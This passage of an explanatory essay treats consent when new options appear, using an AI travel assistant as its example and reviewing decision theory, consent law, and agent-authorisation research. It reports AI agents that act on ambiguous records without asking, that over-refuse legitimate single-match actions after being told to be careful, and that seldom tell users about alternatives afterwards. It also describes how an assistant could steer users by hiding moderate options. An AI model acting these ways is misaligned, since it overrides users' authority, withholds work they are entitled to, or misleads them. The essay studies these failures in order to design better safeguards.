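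Zhao and colleagues tested what agents do with 16 requests of this kind, giving each agent a search tool, a tool for opening records and one action it couldn't undo. Two records fitted each request equally well, and they varied how much of the second record the search showed. They ran 36 earlier agents from many companies, 80 times each per condition. They also ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest Claude and GPT models they had access to in October 2026.

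| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted in over half of runs | Runs in which earlier agents acted | Runs in which each of the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 33 of 36 | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the second | 32 of 36 | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 29 of 35 | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 23 of 36 | 54% | 0% |
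| Both matches | 6 of 36 | 20% | 0% |

When two records match equally well, the request doesn't determine which one to act on, so each act in the last two rows breaks the standard. The earlier agents broke it far more often when the second record appeared only as a number. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked, so they weren't failing to read it, and most of those that reported it correctly still acted in at least a quarter of runs. The newest models opened the second record every time and then stopped.

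Agents that opened the second record rarely acted, while agents that left it unopened acted in about three quarters of runs. This is weaker evidence than the table because the agents chose whether to open the record, and more careful agents may be both more likely to open it and less likely to act. The researchers assigned whether the search returned a count or a list, so the difference between those two conditions is an effect of the tool.

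Telling agents to be careful worked only partly. When the researchers told them to act only within what the user's words authorised and to ask if more than one record fitted, acting on a count fell from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents then mostly refused to act even when there was only one record, and only seven became properly selective.

The user's claims also affect whether an agent goes ahead. Among agents that normally acted on a single match, ending the request with "There is only one" raised the rate of acting on a count of two from 65% to 78%. Agents did much better when the false claim was about the record they were about to change. Agents that reliably deleted empty folders deleted a folder containing an item in 28% of runs when told to delete it because it was empty, compared with 67% when the user hadn't said it was empty. So if Ana says "the plane and the coach are the only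 ways to get there", an assistant may believe her when it should correct her.

Even the newest models could not detect a second matching record when the tool gave no sign of it. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one match or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases, and added caution will lower both rates by the same amount. To show the harm, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode to tau-bench, a standard test in which agents serve a shop's customers. When the lookup returned that customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A lookup that required the customer's street before returning any account prevented this, and the agents completed about as many tasks as when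 only one customer matched.

In the same way, an assistant that searches a site selling only flights will never find the night train, however careful it is. Its developer can fix that by giving it a tool that covers trains.

The results are less informative about whether an assistant that does find the train will stop before buying the flight. A second Sophia Silva makes the request ambiguous, whereas Ana asked quite clearly for a flight and the night train is an alternative to it. None of the tests measured whether agents pause because the user might prefer something she didn't ask for, so an agent could handle every duplicate reservation correctly and still buy the flight without mentioning the train.

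It works better to apply the look-or-ask standard to the facts a purchase depends on, such as whether this is the right Thursday and the right airport, and to use the calculation for better options that the assistant happens to find. It would be a mistake to count "there is nothing better" among those facts, because no assistant could confirm it when there is always another website to search.

The "Disclosed" condition corresponds to buying a refundable ticket and telling Ana, and the evidence here is discouraging. Zhao and colleagues let 13 earlier agents take an action that could be undone. Several became more willing to act, but 11 of the 12 that acted on a count told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. Developers who rely on agents to go ahead and tell people afterwards should check that the agents do tell them.

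### Who decides which options come into view

So far the assistant has been honest. But whoever searches for options also decides which ones the other person hears about, and can gain by leaving some out.

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, work out when. One of their examples is a company's purchasing manager. He knows what each task needs and the company doesn't, so it gives him a list of approved products and lets him choose. He always wants something a bit higher on some scale than the company would like. The company can only approve products it has heard of, but he can tell it about more before it writes the list.

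Here is their model with example numbers. Products cost from £0 to £100. The manager's ideal price for a task is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the company's is always £20 lower.

1. If the company knows about every product, it approves everything up to £60. When the manager wants to spend more than that, his ideal price averages £80, so the company's averages £60.
2. Now suppose the company knows of no products near £60. The manager tells it about everything except those between about £43 and £77.
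3. The company would like to stop at £60 but can't. If it stops at £43, it gets poor products for demanding tasks. The one at £77 is just as close to £60, so the company might as well approve it, and if the gap were a penny narrower at the top, it would strictly prefer to.
4. The manager can now spend £77, which a fully informed company would never have allowed.

He can no longer buy anything between £43 and £60, but he is much better off overall. If each side's loss is the square of the difference between the price it wanted and the price paid, his average loss falls by about two thirds and the company's rises by about a quarter.

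He didn't lie to the company, and all the products he showed were real. He gained by hiding the moderate options and showing the extreme ones. An assistant whose maker earns more on expensive tickets could do the same to Ana by showing her a gruelling bus ride and a costly flight but not the train in between.

The trick fails if the company already knows about the £60 product, and then the manager does best by revealing everything. It also depends on the company not suspecting that there are products it hasn't heard of. Auster and Pavoni assume, in line with reverse Bayesianism, that hearing about new products doesn't change what the company believes about its tasks. They compare this unaware company with one that can describe every possible product but doesn't know which are available. Under their main assumption about the company's preferences, the uncertain company does better than the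 unaware one, because it would approve the whole range up to a limit, including any products in the middle that turned out to exist.

There is some evidence that this happens. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors, and the less knowledgeable ones reported being offered fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. The data are self-reported and don't show that advisers hid anything on purpose, but the pattern matches the model's prediction.

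Disclosure is sometimes more profitable than silence. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study a buyer who doesn't know how low or how high a contractor's costs could be. If she has overlooked only lower costs, no contractor mentions them, even if his own are that low, because it would make them all look expensive. If she has overlooked only higher costs, the contractors who have them speak up, since otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. So Ana can expect an assistant that earns a commission to be quick to mention anything that makes the flight look good.

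*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examined chat assistants that recommend sponsored products. A short request for a neutral comparison table made open-source models recommend these products 47 times less often, and stopped every OpenAI model tested from recommending them. But this worked only for users who knew to ask. A person who has never thought of the train is unlikely to notice that it is missing from the assistant's suggestions, so it is better for the assistant to produce the comparison without being asked.

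### Asking until the answer changes

The opposite fault is asking too often. Suppose Ana says no to the train, and each further request has a 10% chance of getting a yes because she is tired or taps the wrong button. After ten more requests, the chance of at least one yes is 1 - 0.9^10, or about 65%. That yes would be poor evidence of what she wants, because her preferences haven't changed.

European law already limits how often some companies can ask again for consent to use personal data. Under Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a very large platform that needs a user's consent to combine her data across services may not repeat a refused request for the same purpose more than once in a year. Draft guidelines from 2025 also rule out slightly altered requests, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. A proposed reform, the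 Digital Omnibus, would make companies wait six months after a refusal before asking again. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a compromise text in the EU Council keeps that rule.

These rules don't cover train tickets, and a fixed period would suit Ana badly, because six months is far too long if the price of the train halves this afternoon. The need to ask her again should depend on whether something relevant has changed since she answered. That would include a much cheaper berth, but not a more enthusiastic description of the same berth.

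The Omnibus proposal also has a rule for people who have said yes. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a company couldn't ask for consent again for the same purpose while it could still lawfully rely on the consent it had. That is sensible for cookies, but an assistant that followed the rule rigidly would have to keep quiet about the train because Ana's permission to buy the flight was still valid. Valid consent is a good reason not to repeat a question, but asking Ana whether she still wants the flight now that there is a train is a new question.

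### What a fair request contains

A fair request has to avoid both faults, so it should tell Ana enough to reconsider without pushing her towards an answer. It should contain:

- *What has changed.* Ana needs to know that there is a night train and that the assistant hasn't bought the flight yet. If the train is running because of trouble at the airport, she needs to know that too.
- *A comparison on the same terms.* The price, arrival time and main drawbacks of the train belong next to those of the flight. If the assistant has left out other serious options, it should say so and offer to show them, since a choice between two extremes can be misleading even when both descriptions are accurate.
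- *Any interest in the answer.* If the assistant's maker earns commission on one of the tickets, Ana should hear about it before she chooses.
- *One question that settles the matter.* In Zhao and colleagues' shop test, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after they had raised a doubt about it. In ten of those cases, the customer's answer couldn't have told the two accounts apart. "Shall I go ahead?" has the same weakness if Ana can't tell which ticket it refers to.
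- *What happens if she says no or doesn't reply.* She also needs to know how long she has.

Refusing should be as easy as agreeing. Bruegel's *Europe’s digital competition law can give users more effective control* explains that the Digital Markets Act requires this of large platforms and forbids designs that deceive or manipulate people into consenting. The assistant can still recommend the train. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* distinguishes persuasion, which appeals openly to someone's judgement, from manipulation, which covertly undermines it. The assistant would be persuading her if it said "I'd take the train because it saves you a hotel", but manipulating her if it invented a deadline to hurry her.

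All of this fits in a short message:

> I haven't bought your flight yet, because I found a night train. It costs £35 less and arrives at 7 am, two hours before the flight, but you'd have to sleep on board. My maker earns commission on the flight and not on the train. Would you like the flight or the train? The cheap flight fare may sell out tonight, so if I don't hear from you by 6 pm, I'll buy the flight as you asked.

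The last sentence is fair only because Ana's agreement to the flight still stands. The assistant couldn't write "I'll buy the train unless you object", since she has never agreed to a train and her silence wouldn't count as agreement. If her consent to the flight had lapsed, the assistant would have to end the message by saying that it won't buy anything until she replies.

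## Consenting in advance to options not yet thought of

Ana may know that she hasn't thought of every option. Suppose she tells her assistant, "There may be some other way to get there, but just book the flight." If there turns out to be a night train, has she already agreed to take the flight instead?

Contract law has a rule for a similar situation. Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, someone bears the risk of a mistake if she knew when she made the contract that she had limited knowledge of the relevant facts, but treated it as sufficient. New York courts call this conscious ignorance. New York Appellate Digest (2017) reports a dispute over whether certain items were ancient, in which the court also counted people as consciously ignorant if they could easily have found out the truth. But under section 157 of the Restatement,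 carelessness alone doesn't stop someone from undoing a contract.

The rule applies to Ana if she said "there may be some other way", but not if she thought only of a plane and a coach. Dougherty makes the same distinction. But the rule is for deciding which party to a contract bears a loss. It doesn't settle how big a surprise Ana accepted, or whether the assistant may keep quiet about the train before paying.

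### Putting a number on the unknown

In Karni and Vierø's original model, people always believe that they know every possible consequence. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) drops that assumption by adding a consequence called "none of the above". This third consequence raises the number of Ana's states from four to nine, just as getting stranded did. She can fully describe only the original four. In the other five, at least one option ends in a way she hasn't thought of.

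Her probability for the undescribed states comes from how she values a bet. The bet is a ticket that gets her there on time if one of those five states occurs and late otherwise. If she likes it exactly as much as a lottery with a 10% chance of getting her there on time, her probability of discovering something is 10%. The bet can be settled because she already knows about both prizes, arriving on time and arriving late.

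How much she values the unknown consequence is harder to work out, since nobody can hand her a prize they can't describe. Karni and Vierø instead use a promise that applies only if the discovery happens: "if something new turns up, you'll get it, whatever it is." Comparing that promise with promises of familiar consequences shows how much she values the unknown. The value is high if the unknown excites her and low if she fears it. In their example, a sailor can reach India by the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope or by sailing west, where something unimaginable might happen. Fear of the unknown would count against going west.

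The model shows when a discovery should leave Ana's choice alone. Suppose she gives a 2% chance to the flight ending in some way she can't describe, values that at -400, and assumes that the coach would then be on time. By the same arithmetic as for getting stranded, the flight scores 80 - 480 × 0.02 = 70.4 and the coach 60 + 40 × 0.02 = 60.8. Then she learns that a missed connection could strand her overnight:

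- If the chance is 2%, getting stranded is worth -400 and she thinks that nothing else remains to be discovered, both scores stay the same. She has put a name to a risk she had already counted.
- If the chance is 10%, the flight scores 32 and the coach 64. She had allowed for a surprise, but for a much less likely one.

She might also decide that more surprises remain. Karni and Vierø keep the probability ratios among the fully describable states fixed, and likewise those among the rest, but they let the total probability of the rest rise or fall. It might fall, as when explorers found new parts of the Earth and fewer remained to be found, or rise, as when the discovery of DNA's structure made people realise how much more they didn't know.

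### When it makes sense to stop looking

Karni and Vierø model new consequences and leave new options to future work, but a simple calculation extends the idea to options. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a better option will turn up by tonight, and that it would be worth £50 more to her than the flight. Waiting is worth 0.2 × £50 = £10. If the fare will probably rise by £15 by then, she is right to settle for the flight now.

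If the assistant then finds a train worth £50 more to her, her decision was still reasonable, because she knew this could happen and judged that it wasn't worth waiting for. Her consent survives an ordinary discovery like this.

That doesn't mean the assistant should say nothing. Ana decided not to pay £15 for a chance of something better. Now that the assistant has found the train, hearing about it costs her only the £2 interruption. She accepted the risk that nobody would find the train in time, but she didn't agree that the assistant could find it and not tell her.

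Her acceptance also has limits, as all consent does. Suppose the organisers announce that people can attend the meeting by video, which would save Ana the whole fare and a day of travelling. She had allowed for "some other way to get there", but she hadn't considered attending without travelling. Her remark is therefore poor evidence that she would still want a nonrefundable ticket, and the assistant should treat her consent as lapsed until she answers.

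The £50 doesn't show where those limits lie, because it is an average. Ana might expect every better option to be worth about £50. Or she might expect nine in ten to be worth £20 and one in ten £320, which also averages £50. A £320 improvement would astonish her in the first case but not in the second.

Discovering an option can change the calculation even if the option is useless. If the night train turns out to be full, Ana may still conclude that she knows less about travelling between these cities than she thought. If she raises her estimate of the chance of finding something better from 0.2 to 0.4, waiting is worth £20, and she should no longer settle for the flight.

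### Whether "something else" deserves a probability

These calculations need a number for "something else", the catch-all that de Canson wants every set of possibilities to include. Romanovskiy (2022) disagrees in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, concluding that people may include a catch-all but don't always have to.

A catch-all is attractive mainly because it keeps some credence in reserve. When a new possibility appears, a person can take its credence from the reserve and leave her other beliefs alone. Michael Strevens also warns that scientists whose credences in the known theories add up to 1 commit themselves to terrible bets against new ones. Romanovskiy applies this to Liudmila, who is expecting a surprise dinner at a Surinamese, Indonesian or Italian restaurant. If she is certain that it will be one of the three, she should accept a bet that pays her nothing if she is right and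 costs her everything she owns if she is wrong, which is absurd. Romanovskiy replies that offering her the bet makes her think of other restaurants, so the example shows only that she needs a catch-all from then on.

De Canson argues that nobody should be certain of something only experience can settle until experience has settled it. Romanovskiy answers that Liudmila has only assumed for now that her list is complete, and that she can revise it later. This is a good defence of someone who never considers whether other options exist, but it doesn't help someone like Ana, who has just said there may be another way.

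People often have no basis for assigning a credence to the catch-all, and this is the strongest reason for leaving it out. Scientists judge a new theory partly by its simplicity and scope, so they can't judge one that nobody has formulated. The history of science may justify a high credence that physicists will replace their deepest theories, but it provides little evidence about whether historians have missed an explanation of where syphilis came from. If someone asked Liudmila about other restaurants, she might reply that she has no idea.

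It can be even harder to say how well "something else" would explain new evidence. This is easy for a pregnancy test, because the only alternative to being pregnant is not being pregnant, so the test's false-positive rate gives the answer. But nobody can calculate how probable an experimental result would be if some unknown theory were true. John Earman adds that the credence reserved for unknown theories shrinks with each discovery, so later theories may start with too little to be accepted.

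Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn avoid these problems by including the catch-all but leaving its numbers blank. In an example of theirs that Romanovskiy discusses, a hygiene inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She thinks that each has a 20% chance of testing positive if the restaurant breaks the hygiene rules and a 1% chance if it doesn't. All five test positive:

1. If she started out undecided, a violation is now 0.2^5 / 0.01^5 = 3.2 million times as likely as the alternative.
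2. But even a violation would produce five positives only 0.03% of the time, so she looks for another explanation and thinks of a contaminated testing kit.
3. A contaminated kit would make all five tests positive for certain. If she gives it the same initial credence as a violation, it is now 1 / 0.2^5 = 3,125 times as likely.

With this method, Ana didn't need a number for "something else". But it only compares the explanations she has thought of, and she needs an actual probability to decide whether to wait.

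The assistant may be able to estimate the chance of finding a better option. If it found one in 20 of its last 100 similar searches, 0.2 is a sensible estimate. Without a record like that, Ana's remark shows that she knowingly took a risk, but not how big she thought the risk was.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone deciding whether to have such an experience expects her awareness to grow. She doesn't know which outcome will occur, or even what all the possible outcomes are.

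That raises a problem for consent to some medical treatments, such as psychedelic therapy, in which patients may feel their sense of self dissolve and may come out with different values. Jacobs argues in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) that these patients can't judge, even roughly, what each possible outcome would mean for them, whereas patients facing ordinary medical uncertainty can if they know the outcomes and their probabilities.

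In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) argues that many patients can give informed consent anyway. Someone with severe depression knows how bad her situation is and wants it to change. She can also rely on trial results instead of her imagination. One meta-analysis found that 57% of patients responded to the treatment, while 0.9% of participants in two research programmes had negative symptoms after their sessions. In effect, the trials give her a probability and an approximate value for an experience she can't picture, which is what Karni and Vierø's model requires.

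Villiger's argument depends on how much the patient wants to escape her present situation. It doesn't apply to Paul's example of a blind saxophonist who has built a life he loves around touch and sound and is considering surgery that would let him see. It may not apply to many smokers either. In one study, people who had taken psychedelics to stop smoking later described quitting as one of the least important results, which suggests they hadn't understood what the treatment would mean for them. The favourable figures also come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic disorders.

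The speed of the change matters too. In ordinary psychotherapy, a patient who doesn't like how she is changing can stop after any session. A single psychedelic session can change a patient permanently, so her consent has to cover much more in advance.

### Agreements that leave room for the unknown

Biobanks, which store people's samples and data for research, have to ask for consent before anyone knows what the research will be. One solution is broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a range of future studies. HHS describes it as a substitute for ordinary informed consent in certain circumstances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) allows it only for storing, maintaining and later studying identifiable information and samples, so it doesn't cover consent to future operations.

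The consent form must describe the future research well enough to satisfy a reasonable person, according to CITI Program's *Understanding Broad Consent* (2017). If donors won't be told about each study, the regulations also require the form to state that they might have refused some of the studies. Anyone who signs after reading that has knowingly accepted that they may not learn of every study.

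Broad consent still can't cover research outside its description. In a case from Rutgers (2021), people gave blood samples after being told that researchers would use them "only" to study colon cancer. Another researcher wants to use the samples to study Alzheimer's disease, without learning the donors' names. Consent to "medical research" would have covered this, but the word "only" excludes it, and hiding the names doesn't change what the donors agreed to. A broad description can also cover too much. Someone who agreed to "genetic research" may be appalled to learn that it includes predicting people's faces from their DNA.

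Dynamic consent deals with this by keeping in contact with donors, typically through an online account where they learn about new studies and can change their choices. This works well for people who keep logging in. But some lose interest, change their email address or die, and the biobank then needs a rule for how to treat their silence. If it keeps using their samples, it is relying on broad consent again.

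Ana could give her assistant a standing instruction instead, such as "switch if it saves over £50". Like the clause that lets a company's board leave a merger for a better offer, it deals with new options before they appear. It also does something that her permission to buy a flight never could, because it authorises the assistant to buy a substitute. The trouble is that it measures every option by price:

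| What the assistant finds | Does the instruction cover it? | What Ana would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| A night train that saves £60 | Yes | Hard to say, because she may hate sleeping on trains |
| Five local buses that save £70 | By its words | The flight |
| A better-timed flight that saves £45 | No | The better-timed flight |

She can add conditions, such as a limit of one change, which would rule out the buses. But she can do this only for drawbacks she has thought of. It would be better to add "and ask me first if anything about it might surprise me". She would then be asked about the night train, but not about a cheaper seat on a similar flight.

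Suppose that 90% of the options that meet Ana's instruction are worth £60 more to her than the flight, and the other 10% are worth £200 less. If the assistant switches automatically, she gains 0.9 × £60 - 0.1 × £200 = £34 on average. If it asks first, she gains 0.9 × £60 - £2 = £52 on average, because she can turn down the bad options and asking takes off only £2. With these values, switching automatically is better only if fewer than 1% of the options are bad. So a standing instruction is most useful when the options are very similar, or when Ana can't answer in time.

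### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

Another approach is to reinterpret the original agreement in light of what the person has since become aware of. This approach comes from work on updateless agents, which choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it even if they later learn something that makes one of its steps look bad. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what such an agent should do when it discovers a possibility its plan left out.

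They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who can predict her perfectly. If he expects her to keep going whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If she swerves while he keeps going, she gets -1, and if they crash, she gets -10. So she commits to never swerving. Then he keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve either.

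If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the thought and sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability, p, she should have given to such drivers at the start, had she thought of them. Never swerving would then have been worth -10p, and a plan to swerve if he kept going would have been worth -1. So she should swerve if p is above 0.1.

This approach to consent separates bad luck from new possibilities. Suppose Ana and a colleague need to get to the meeting, but the plane has only one seat left. They agree to toss a coin for it and that the loser will take the coach. Ana loses. Wishing she had won doesn't release her from the agreement. But if they then discover the night train, they can ask what they would have agreed to before the toss if they had known about it. Probably the winner would still have got the plane seat, and the loser could have chosen between the coach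 and the train.

The same question helps with Ana's instruction to her assistant. Even if she had thought of night trains when she gave it, she wouldn't have known whether a berth would be free tonight. If waiting for one was worth £10 and cost £15, she would have had no reason to wait. But she could have said, "Book the flight now, and tell me if you come across a train before you pay." That costs her almost nothing, so it is a better plan than waiting or ignoring the train.

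Other people can exploit open-mindedness. Alice's opponent may be an ordinary driver who keeps going because this will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. She then gets -1 instead of 0. Similarly, a seller could keep showing Ana new possibilities to unsettle an agreement she was happy with. Macé and colleagues consider a version that ignores new possibilities whenever taking them into account would make the agent exploitable. They reject it because Alice would then crash into drivers who really are reckless, and they prove that no approach can always avoid both problems.

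It is also unclear how people should work out what they would have believed. Alice keeps going if she decides that p should have been 0.05, but swerves if she decides it should have been 0.2. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of p to separate principles and note that reverse Bayesianism can't serve as a general one. Someone who regrets an agreement could easily settle on a probability that gets her out of it.

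Another objection is that an agent that revises its commitments has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, replies that keeping to the original plan makes sense only if the agent trusts the beliefs behind it. In his example, a being called Omega tosses a coin once, gets tails and asks you for $100 every week from then on. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted you would pay on tails. A strictly updateless person keeps paying forever. Demski thinks real people are still learning which starting beliefs they endorse, so they need room to revise them. That seems right for Ana, who never carefully checked whether a plane and a coach were her only options.

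Like any other prediction of Ana's answer, the approach can help the assistant decide whether to pause and ask her, but it doesn't count as her consent to buying a train ticket, and it doesn't undo a contract with the airline.

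## Keeping an AI agent's record of permissions up to date

Ana's assistant can't tell whether her permission still holds unless it has a record of what she agreed to. The conversation is a poor record, because it may be long, Ana may have changed her mind halfway through, and the fares in it may be out of date. If the assistant asked her about everything again whenever anything changed, she would soon stop reading the questions. It works better to store each permission with the facts it depends on, so that a change in one fact cancels only the permissions that depend on that fact.

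*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of this kind. In its example, a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, then moves B's trip to another day. The agent has to drop the flight it picked for B, but nothing has changed for A. A system that checks one action at a time could block B's new booking for being too expensive, but it wouldn't identify what else the change affects. A system that approves the whole task at once would make the user approve A's booking again too.

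### How the graph works

The record is a graph, which means a set of items, called nodes, with arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. There are three kinds of node:

- *Authority* is something the user has permitted, such as a price limit of $100.
- *Evidence* is a fact from a source the developer trusts, such as the airline's current fare of $80.
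- *Derived* nodes hold whatever the software works out from other nodes, such as a payment of $80.

Every node has a version number, and each derived node lists the versions of the nodes it came from. The software tracks separately whether a derived value is up to date and whether the user has authorised it. The second question depends on the node's mode, which the developer chooses:

- *Inherit:* the node has authority if the permissions it depends on do. If a user permits a trip on Thursday, the date on the booking form inherits that permission.
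- *Bounded:* the same applies, but a stated limit must also hold.
- *Confirm:* the user must approve this particular result. For example, someone who pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate loses the other $152. Permission to use the certificate doesn't cover that loss, so the agent has to ask about it separately.

The $80 payment is a bounded node. Suppose the fare goes up before the agent pays:

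1. At first the fare is $80 and the limit is $100, so the payment is up to date and authorised.
2. The airline raises the fare to $120. The fare node gets a new version, which makes the old payment node out of date.
3. The software recalculates the payment as $120. It is up to date again, but it exceeds the limit, so the user hasn't authorised it.
4. The agent shows the user the new fare and the $20 excess, and asks whether to raise the limit for this booking. If the user agrees, the software checks the purchase again before the agent pays.

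Only the nodes that depend on the fare change. If the fare was for passenger B, the permission for A's booking stands throughout.

Suppose an agent lacks the current fare, the total it calculates from the fare, the card charge it copies from the total, and the user's permission to give the airline a passport number. If the total and the card charge both use the inherit mode, they follow from the fare, so the agent needs only the fare and the permission. It can get the fare from the airline and has to ask the user only for the permission.

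Wang and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one smallest adequate list of missing items. If you follow the inherit links backwards from any missing item, you eventually reach one with no missing items further back. No other missing item can supply it, so every adequate list must include it. But a short list doesn't guarantee a short conversation, because the answers may reveal a new problem, such as a fare above the limit.

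Each check therefore has one of three results. The agent may go ahead, it must first obtain what is missing, or it must stop because the action breaks a business rule that the user cannot waive.

### How well it works

The researchers tested the graph on tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, with and without the graph. Two AI reviewers judged whether each change the agents made followed company policy and had the customer's authorisation, and a person settled any disagreements. These are the airline results:

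| Model | Safe changes, without → with the graph | Tasks completed safely, without → with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.3% → 100% | 60% → 80% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 49.1% → 87.9% | 50% → 64% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 58.4% → 94.7% | 50% → 72% |

Across both kinds of task, the number of tasks with at least one unsafe change fell from 75 to 8, out of 492. Shop tasks improved less because the models already made few unsafe changes there. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed slightly fewer shop tasks safely with the graph (85.1%) than without it (86.8%).

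It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from cancelling only the affected permissions. When the software instead cancelled every permission after each change, the share of airline tasks completed safely fell from 80% to 64% for DeepSeek and from 72% to 68% for Gemini, and stayed at 64% for GPT. Each model attempted the 50 tasks only once, so Gemini's drop of four percentage points amounts to two tasks.

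ClosureBench, a second test by the same researchers, shows a larger difference. It takes actions that agents had proposed, changes a permission or a fact, and limits how many missing items the software can obtain. With a limit of four, the graph completed 91.7% of cases safely, compared with 37.5% for cancelling everything. With a limit of 16, the figures were 100% and 79.2%. But the researchers designed these cases to exercise the features of their own method, and used fixed rules instead of a live model.

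The graph also relies on the developer to specify what each action depends on. If the developer leaves something out, the software won't detect changes to it.

### Adding the night train to the graph

Suppose Ana told her assistant to book a particular flight for up to £100. Her permission for that flight and the £100 limit are authority nodes, the £90 fare is evidence, and the payment is a derived node. Then the assistant finds a night train for £55. It can add the train's fare to the graph as evidence, but no arrow leads from that fare to the payment. Wang and colleagues prove that a change can alter only the nodes that depend on it. The software therefore still authorises the flight, and nothing prompts the assistant to mention the train.

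Ana did permit the flight, so this is correct but incomplete. None of the graph's three results means "go ahead, but tell her".

Now suppose that she asked for "the cheapest way there" and that the coach costs £95:

| Node | Kind | Before the train | After the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cheapest way there | Authority | In force | In force |
| Options found | Evidence | Flight £90, coach £95 | Flight £90, coach £95, train £55 |
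| Cheapest option | Derived | Flight | Train |
| Payment | Derived | £90 to the airline | £55 to the railway |

This time the discovery changes the payment, so the assistant can't go ahead with the flight. In the inherit mode, it may buy the train ticket instead, because Ana left the means open. If the developer treats a night on board as a new consequence that needs the confirm mode, the assistant has to ask her first.

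The table works only because the record includes the comparison. If the assistant had stored just its conclusion, "flight, £90", adding the train would again change nothing. Adding the train would also change nothing if the comparison depended only on the flight and coach fares, since the train doesn't affect either. The comparison has to depend on the whole list of options, so that a new entry makes it out of date.

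Ana's actual instruction, "a flight rather than the coach", is harder to store. A developer could make the payment depend on the list of options and put it in the confirm mode, where an approval lapses when anything it depends on gets a new version. But then adding any option to the list, even a route on five local buses, would cancel her approval.

The bounded mode suits this better. The developer could add a condition such as "no other option saves more than £20". If the five buses cost £80, they save £10, so Ana's permission for the flight still holds. The train saves £35, so the assistant has to stop and ask. But a price limit would miss a train that costs the same as the flight and arrives much earlier. To choose better conditions, the developer has to know what Ana cared about.

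### What the record must hold

The record therefore needs two things besides the permission itself: the options Ana compared and the reason for her choice.

The assistant can check the list of options to see whether the train is new to Ana. If she has already turned it down, the assistant shouldn't keep raising it. The list should separate the options Ana considered from the ones only the assistant has seen. If the assistant looks at 200 routes and shows her two, her choice between them is weak evidence of what she thinks about the other 198.

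Her reason for choosing the flight determines which discoveries matter. If she chose it because it was the cheapest, a cheaper train undermines her choice, but a more expensive and more punctual one doesn't. If she wanted the best chance of arriving on time, only the more punctual train undermines it. If she wants to sit with a colleague who is on the same flight, neither train matters much. Fog at the airport matters in all three cases, because each reason depends on the plane taking off.

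Agency law requires an agent to read an old instruction in light of the principal's objectives. "Buy the 9 am flight" doesn't mention any objectives, so the assistant also needs to know her reason for it.

People often don't explain their instructions. The assistant can guess Ana's reason from her earlier trips, or ask "is that for the price or the time?" when she gives the instruction. If it guesses, it should record the reason as a guess, because it may be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, if the assistant has stored "cheapest" but Ana cared about the time, it won't tell her about a faster train.

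### Other rules for asking again

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a consent record for agents that use other companies' services. An agent reads the terms before using a service and records whether it understands and accepts each clause. If it disputes a clause, the service refuses only the functions that clause governs. Each time the agent consents again, it adds a new record that links to the previous one, so anyone can check what it had agreed to when it took a particular action. The idea came from a similar system that Kadaboina built for human customers, whose median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds.

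The agent has to consent again after any of three changes:

- The service publishes new terms.
- The agent itself changes, for example because it gets a new model or new tools.
- The agent starts working for someone else.

These triggers would catch a change in an airline's refund rules before the assistant paid, but they wouldn't normally catch a new train. The second trigger comes closest, because an assistant that gained a tool for searching railway timetables would count as changed. But the assistant would then reread the airline's terms rather than ask Ana whether she still wanted to fly.

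A fourth trigger for new options would be easy to add, but new options are hard to detect. An airline numbers each version of its terms, whereas nobody publishes a numbered list of Ana's options, so the assistant has to notice the train and judge whether it matters.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) treats consent as a boundary on what an agent may do. If a user lets an agent search one project folder, further searches there go through automatically, but a search of the whole home directory prompts a new request for permission. On recorded sessions, the software let through 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. But buying Ana's flight stays inside the boundary, so the software wouldn't interrupt the purchase even if the train were a much better option.

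#### Looking first and choosing later

*Staged authorisation* changes when the person gives permission. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) suggest letting an agent explore within limits before it commits to a plan. Ana could tell the assistant to look at every way of travelling but buy nothing. The night train would then be on the list when she chose, provided it was running by that time.

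In the next stage, the agent looks for a plan that is good enough and requires only permissions it already has. Zhou and Zhang write the second condition as A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions plan π requires and G is the set the user has granted. If there is no such plan, the agent can ask for more permission, accept a more modest result or seek clarification.

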